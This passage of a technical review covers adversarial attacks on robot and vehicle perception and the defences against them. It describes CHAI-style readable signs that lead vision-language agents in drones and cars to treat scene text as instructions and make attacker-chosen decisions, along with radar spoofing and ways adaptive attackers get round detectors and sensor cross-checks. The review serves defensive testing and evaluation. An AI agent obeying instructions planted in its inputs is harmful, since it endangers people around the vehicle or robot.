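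The attacker must know the agent's task or prompt and be able to query the agent, but does not need its parameters. A language model first produces a shortlist of possible words, because searching the whole vocabulary would take too long. A gradient-free optimiser then tries combinations of wording, colour and position, and keeps those that lead to the attacker's chosen decision across several images. A sign with a promising message may still have no effect if it looks wrong.

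The table shows how often the agent made the attacker's chosen decision, with and without the sign. The first three rows come from images that the team had not used to design the signs. The last two come from tests with a real vehicle.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing of a drone | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
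| Finding and tracking objects from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decisions | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real vehicle, sign on a vehicle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle, sign elsewhere | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs worked on unfamiliar images, in the physical world, and against two quite different models. However, the column without signs shows that InternVL2.5 often made the attacker's chosen mistake anyway, and the sign added only 18 percentage points on its driving decisions. The results also lack a control sign with an unrelated message in the same size and style, which would show how much of the effect comes from the sign's message.

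Gradient-made patches and readable signs cause errors in different ways. A patch distorts the model's features, usually with a pattern that has no meaning for people. A CHAI sign works when the model reads it correctly and then treats text that anyone could have put there as an instruction with authority over its task. Better recognition would not help and might make the attack more reliable. Transfer of a patch depends on the surrogate and the victim having similar features, while transfer of a sign requires only that both process the same language. Distance and lighting affect a sign only as far as they make the words illegible.

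These tests measure the agent's decision, such as proceeding when it should stop. Whether the vehicle then moves dangerously depends on the software that carries out the decision, as it does in attacks on traffic signs. A vision-language-action model has no such software between its output and the robot arm, but Burbano and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Policies that take radio input

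All the robot policies in these experiments perceive their surroundings through cameras. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cover radar attacks that could lead to braking or collisions, but only in systems with separate perception and planning, and they exclude end-to-end driving models. These studies therefore include no comparable test of a policy that turns radar or other radio signals directly into movement.

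The results for patches do not carry over to that case. A patch stays in place for the whole task without further effort, whereas a radio attacker faces the alignment and channel problems described earlier for as long as the robot moves. Hunt and colleagues' radar test with moving cars comes closest, but it included no braking system. A comparable test would run the policy in a closed loop and measure task failure with no transmission, with random noise, and with the designed waveform received at the same power as the noise.

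## Defences, and what a passed test shows

Most of the systems in the experiments so far had no defence designed for the attack they faced. Adding one often cuts the attack's success rate, but the lower figure means little until someone has tried an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the model's gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place. Adaptive attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee, and names adversarial training as the exception.

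### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small on clean inputs. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst inputs that an attacker could produce within the limit S:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training perturbs each batch of examples by attacking the current model, usually with FGSM or PGD, then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples with their correct labels. With ten-step PGD, each update takes about eleven times the computation of an ordinary one, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained normally. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images after this training, compared with 89.4% before.

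Knowing that a model was adversarially trained gives an attacker little advantage, because the training already used white-box attacks on the model. This probably explains why adversarial training has held up better than other defences. An adaptive attacker instead looks for a kind of change that the training did not cover. For example, a model trained against changes of up to 8 intensity levels per pixel has not been trained on printed patches, which change a few pixels by any amount.

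*Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, by Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues, tests a classifier that identifies radio transmitters from images of their signals. The system makes each image by sorting 100,000 I/Q samples into a 224-by-224 grid and treating the count in each cell as a pixel. It identified six transmitters without error. The team then trained generative networks to imitate each transmitter's images, and for three of the six, the imitations cut the classifier's accuracy to below 0.32. After the team retrained the classifier with an extra "adversary" class made of such images, it rejected more than 99% of them, but its accuracy on genuine transmitters fell to 0.98.

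The team does not report retraining the generators against the hardened classifier, as an adaptive attacker would. They also fed the generated images directly to the classifier, so the test did not require an attacker to produce a matching waveform.

The same study retrained the classifier against FGSM perturbations. Under the strongest of these, its accuracy was about 0.81 on average and 0.52 for the worst device. However, the paper describes the perturbation as a random whole number added to each cell. That is closer to noise than to FGSM, so the result may overstate the protection against an attacker who uses gradients.

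### Hardening one sensor can weaken another

Adversarial training is harder to apply when a model combines sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on detectors that use a camera and lidar. One used early fusion, adding lidar depth to the image as extra channels. Another joined the features of two separate encoders, which the paper calls late fusion, although it matches the earlier description of middle fusion.

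Before any adversarial training, the early-fusion detector had a mean average precision of 0.361 on clean driving scenes, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. Fusion also made the detectors more robust to attacks on a single sensor. Adversarial training against perturbations of the whole camera image lowered the early-fusion detector's clean score to 0.200, below that of either single sensor. It also made the detector less robust to camera attacks, except at strengths where every model failed.

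The training also made the detectors much more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar data. Training against lidar perturbations weakened resistance to camera attacks too, though by less. The study does not establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that a network trained with an unreliable camera learns to depend more on lidar, so errors in the lidar data do more damage. An attacker can adapt by switching sensors. The second detector did gain some resistance to whole-image attacks, so a tester who reran only that attack would have recorded an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to lidar attacks.

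Training against attacks on both sensors at once helped a little. The jointly trained early-fusion detector did better than the original against perturbations of the whole image or the whole lidar cloud. The other detector still did worse than its original against camera attacks. All the jointly trained models did worse than the originals when the lidar attack could change only points on cars, which is closer to what a physical attacker could do.

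The table shows the loss in clean accuracy on a second dataset, KITTI, again as mean average precision. AVOD is a third detector, scored on cars only.

| Training | Early fusion | Separate encoders | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole camera image perturbed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Camera image perturbed on cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar cloud perturbed | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
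| Lidar cloud perturbed on cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, on cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Confining the perturbations to cars reduced accuracy less in every comparison. In the joint training, it also almost always made the models more robust, even against attacks on the whole input. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against an unrealistically strong attacker makes the model too cautious. For example, one of their detectors learned to draw very large boxes around cars.

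The training method may explain part of the failure, because the team trained with a single-step attack to save time and then tested with PGD, which is stronger. The main test used only 202 scenes. The study did not include radar, so it is indirect evidence about robots that combine a camera with radar.

### Cleaning and masking the input

A builder who cannot retrain the model can try to remove the perturbation before the model processes the input. Kurakin and colleagues found in simulations that blur, noise and JPEG compression can undo most of an iterative attack's successes, and such filters need almost no compute.

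An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the attack. If the filter is differentiable, the attacker computes gradients through it. If not, the attacker can pass the gradient back as if the filter had changed nothing, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* did for printing. If the filter changes at random, the attacker can average over its possible changes, a method called expectation over transformation. Malik and colleagues' random image transformations worked against an attacker who did not know about them, but that result does not show how well they would work against one who did.

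Masking defends against patches. Suppose the frame is 224 pixels square and the builder assumes that no patch is wider than 32 pixels. A mask 64 pixels wide, moved across the frame in steps of at most 33 pixels, takes 36 positions, and at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The system runs the detector on all 36 masked copies. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only one copy, something under that copy's mask is probably suppressing the detection in the others.

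Masking takes 36 runs per frame. It also causes errors, because a mask can cover a small, distant pedestrian. An adaptive attacker can use two patches or a larger one. Movement helps the attacker too, since a patch 32 pixels wide at 10 metres is 64 pixels wide at 5 metres. Masking does little against a radio perturbation that overlaps the whole signal, because no clean part remains.

### Detecting a perturbed radio signal

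A receiver can also leave the signal alone and try to recognise that someone has tampered with it. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* tests two ways of doing this on synthetic signals in four modulations. One uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power:

$$\text{PAPR} = \frac{\max_k |x_k|^2}{\text{mean}_k\, |x_k|^2}$$

Distance weakens a signal's peak and average equally, so their ratio changes less in transmission than the amplitude does. Each modulation has its own typical range of ratios. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a BPSK signal as QPSK, the signal's ratio may still be typical of BPSK.

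The paper compares groups of signals with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups came from the same source. With 50 signals per group, that probability was below 0.001 for three modulations, so the test distinguished adversarial signals from genuine ones. For 16QAM it was 0.24, which is not evidence of a difference, but with 200 signals it fell to 0.014. Small groups can also produce false alarms. In a control comparison, two groups of 50 genuine BPSK signals gave 0.0044, which would have triggered an alarm set at 1%.

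The other method measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability across the possible labels. Once fully trained, the classifier was confident on genuine signals but spread its probability more evenly on adversarial ones, which separated the two groups even more clearly.

Both methods detect only sustained attacks, because an attacker who perturbs a few of every 200 signals would barely change the statistics. The paper also tested only single-step FGSM, and the scattered answers may be specific to it, since iterative attacks often push the model to a confident wrong answer. An adaptive attacker would add a loss term that penalises an abnormal power ratio or low confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used attacks of this kind to bypass ten detectors for images.

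A detector can still be useful if avoiding it forces the attacker to use more power. A builder should therefore report the signal-to-perturbation ratio at which an adaptive attack succeeds with and without the detector.

### Checking that camera, radar and motion agree

Zhou and colleagues propose that camera-radar systems check their sensors against each other, instead of filtering only the radar data and treating the camera as reliable. For a point where the camera estimates a distance d_c and the radar a distance d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, one possible measure of disagreement is

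$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}$$

Suppose a spoofer moves a car's echo from 20 to 35 metres. If the camera's estimate is accurate to within 2 metres and the radar's to within half a metre, e is 15/2.5 = 6, a clear conflict. If the car is at 60 metres and the camera's estimate is accurate to within 8 metres, the same 15-metre shift gives an e of 15/8.5, about 1.8, which might pass as ordinary error. The system could also compare the radar's speed measurement with the movement in the camera images, and compare the two sensors' maps of occupied areas.

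Disagreement between sensors does not by itself show which one is faulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the vehicle's own movement, then trusting the sensor that better matches the prediction. The system could reduce the other sensor's weight, perhaps only in the affected part of the scene, and in severe cases rely on the camera alone or mainly on radar. They propose this design as future work and did not test it.

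The attacks described earlier suggest how an adaptive attacker would respond:

- Mislead every sensor in the same way. With Zhu and colleagues' boards in place, lidar, camera and radar mostly agreed that no car was there, so a consistency check would have raised no alarm.
- Change the error slowly. If a forged position moves by 10 centimetres per frame, a prediction based on earlier frames can absorb the error and begin to confirm it.
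- Exploit the check itself. Blurring the camera would make the system rely on radar, and a forged echo would then have more influence than before. Any disagreement may also make a cautious robot stop, which could be all the attacker wants.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing such a defence at moderate perturbation strengths and on kinds of perturbation not used in its training, and checking whether it relies less on the perturbed sensor. A tester should also include a coordinated attack on both sensors, which Zhou and colleagues excluded from their experiments.

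### Varying the radar's waveform

Spoofers that generate their own chirps have to predict the radar's timing, so randomizing that timing is a defence. Suppose a radar starts each frame at a random moment within a 10-microsecond window and ignores anything that arrives more than half a microsecond after a chirp begins. A forged chirp sent at a fixed time then has a 5% chance of arriving while the radar will accept it. The chance of this happening in three consecutive frames is about 1 in 8,000, and the false object would appear at a different distance each time.

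Changing the sweep rate also helps. If the radar's frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond and the forged chirp's rate is wrong by 1%, the difference frequency drifts by 6 megahertz over a 20-microsecond chirp. The false object's energy then spreads over 30 metres of range instead of forming a sharp peak.

A faster attacker could listen to the first chirp of each frame and synchronise with the few hundred that follow. Ma and colleagues' simulated attacker exploited the repeated chirps at the start of a LoRa packet in the same way. The radar can counter this by varying its timing and sweep rate from chirp to chirp, but this makes it harder to measure speed, which it does by comparing the phase of successive echoes.

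Even this would not stop a device that sends back the radar's own chirp after a delay, because the device copies whatever waveform arrives. Vennam and colleagues' frequency-shifting device would work less well, because the distance it adds depends on the sweep rate, but they did not test it against a radar that keeps changing its settings. Foil and absorbing material work against any waveform in their frequency band.

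### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Every defence so far depends on how hard someone has tried to break it. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the model's answer. The best-known method that works with large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, the output cannot change for any perturbation whose total size ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

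$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The formula holds when p is above one half.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after a perturbation. The perturbation shifts the cloud by δ, but if this shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely coincide, so the share of copies with the top label cannot change much. In the worst case, that share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than R.

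If σ = 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the perturbation is spread evenly over them, each can change by 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0017, which is 0.4 of one grey level out of 255. Certifying resistance to this invisible change requires a classifier that can recognise pictures under noise with a standard deviation of 127 grey levels.

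Radio classifiers fare better in relative terms because they have fewer inputs. With 128 I/Q samples of average power 1, the same radius covers every perturbation at least 25 decibels weaker than the signal. But the added noise would be only 3 decibels weaker than the signal, and few modulation classifiers would reach p = 0.9 with it. Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation, at 10 decibels, would be far outside the certified radius.

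The system estimates a lower bound on p from the copies it classifies. If 100 copies all get the same label, p is above 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 1.6, but processing that many copies of each frame at 30 frames a second would require 300,000 classifications a second. More noise increases σ but usually lowers p.

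An adaptive attack within the radius can succeed only if an unlucky estimate of p has made the certificate wrong. Attackers therefore use larger perturbations, and a patch easily exceeds the radius. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 is a perturbation of size 1, larger than the radius of 0.64. Across a 10-by-10-pixel patch, the certificate covers changes of only about 9 grey levels per value. Adding an object to the scene also far exceeds the radius, and it may change the correct answer.

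### A certificate for several sensors

A single limit on the total size of an attacker's changes suits one sensor better than several. An attacker might be able to alter many lidar points but few pixels, and a limit that combines them has no natural meaning. MMCert, a method by Wang, Fu and colleagues, instead counts the elements changed in each input, which may be pixels, video frames or 3D points, and allows the attacker to give them any value.

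The system randomly keeps k₁ elements of the first input, k₂ of the second and so on, discards the rest, and runs the model on what remains. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed r_i of the n_i elements in input i, the probability that a sample contains none of the changed ones is

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The attack can only affect votes from the other samples, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 1 − q. Apart from small rounding terms, the attack cannot change the result if the leading label leads the next one by at least 2(1 − q).

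Wang and colleagues compared MMCert with an earlier method, randomised ablation, which samples from all inputs as a single pool. In a test of emotion recognition from video and sound, the attacker could change 8 of 108 video frames and 8 of 79,380 audio elements. MMCert certified the correct answer for more than 40% of test cases, while randomised ablation certified none. MMCert does better because it can keep a different share of each input. Wang and colleagues advise keeping less of the input that an attacker can alter more.

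MMCert's certified accuracy was zero with 10 changes to each input, but this does not mean that an attack would have succeeded. Certification at that level requires the leading label to be ahead by about 93 percentage points, and the team could only prove a share of about 91% with its 100 votes, even if they were unanimous. More votes would have certified some cases.

In MMCert's driving test, the system labels the road in a camera image with the help of a lidar depth image. Each image has 465,750 pixels, of which the system kept 9,000 from the camera and 1,000 from the depth image. MMCert again did better than randomised ablation, but with these settings its certificates cover only tiny changes. If the attacker alters a patch of 6 by 6 camera pixels, q falls just below one half and the required lead exceeds 100 percentage points, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the system against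 the patch.

The theorem also covers added and deleted elements, which is how forged echoes and missing detections would appear in a radar point cloud. The team did not test radar, which would be difficult because a pedestrian may produce only three radar points. A sample that keeps a small share of the points would usually contain none of them.

### What a passed or failed test supports

A successful transferred attack proves that the system has a weakness that someone without the model's parameters can exploit in the tested setting. If the attack fails, other surrogates or methods may still succeed. In the 2026 image benchmark, for example, a tester who tried only iterative FGSM would have passed transformer models that OPS fooled almost every time.

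Failure under white-box access is better evidence, provided that the attack was competent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs that a defence has only hidden its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails sometimes when the perturbation limit is removed.

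The last and easiest check is to run the attack with no limit on how much it can change the input. It could then replace the input entirely, so if it still fails, it must be faulty. The attack's success rate should also rise steadily as the limit grows.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| White-box attack succeeds | The model has a weakness at that limit, though an outsider may be unable to exploit it |
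| Transferred attack succeeds and an equal-sized random control fails | An attacker without the model can exploit the weakness in that setting |
| Transferred attack fails | Those surrogates and methods do not work on this system |
| Adaptive white-box attack fails and the checks above find no fault | The model is probably robust at that limit, with confidence that depends on the effort spent |
| A certificate holds | No change within the radius alters the answer for that input |
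| No failures in repeated closed-loop runs | An upper bound on the failure rate for that attack and those conditions |

Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder but is weak evidence of safety. Of the 29 attacks on robot vision in Li and colleagues' table, 20 assume white-box access, and every attacker has that access to the public encoders, such as CLIP or SigLIP, that many robots use. In these robots, only the layers above the encoder are secret, and they can only work with the features it produces. Testers should therefore give the simulated attacker every public component of the system, including the original version of any component that the builder has retrained.

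Systems that seem separate can also fail together if they share an encoder. Suppose an attack defeats the encoder on 5% of inputs, and each of two models built on it fails separately on about another 5%. Each model then fails on about 10% of inputs, and both fail together on just over 5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Giving the second model a different signal representation, as Sahay and colleagues did with radio classifiers, helps only against attackers who did not plan for it.

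### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation limit or pass mark, and the technical standards meant to supply such details are late.

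That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This amending law, whose official text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as some biometric systems, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

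Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. Its requirements can still affect vehicles indirectly, because the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Whether Article 15 applies to delivery robots depends partly on the EU's machinery regulation, which the Omnibus also amends, so their makers should check the amended text before assuming that it does.

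The Omnibus also changes which AI systems count as safety components. A system counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A pedestrian detector that controls a robot's brakes fits this definition, but a network that only improves battery use does not. Needing independent assessment solely because of radio-spectrum or interference risks does not make a product high-risk, so a radio classifier is not automatically high-risk. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Their makers could therefore meet those requirements through a broader security process, but Article 15's separate robustness requirement still applies.

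UN Regulation 155 is the binding rule on attacks against cars. It took effect in 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test their countermeasures and keep monitoring for attacks after sale. The 2021 text lists example threats, including spoofed messages such as false satellite-navigation signals, but does not name adversarial examples. Whether anyone tests a car against an adversarial patch or a forged radar echo therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

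ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for safety-related AI in road vehicles. It builds on existing standards for faults and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed. Developers who follow it argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A failed transfer attack could be part of that evidence, but the specification sets no universal perturbation size that a model must withstand to pass.

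NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary and provides shared terms for attacks and defences. It names three classes of defence that have proved resilient against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation. They also depend on a stated limit on what an attacker can change. For a robot on a pavement, that limit must cover patches and new objects for a result to provide much evidence of safety.
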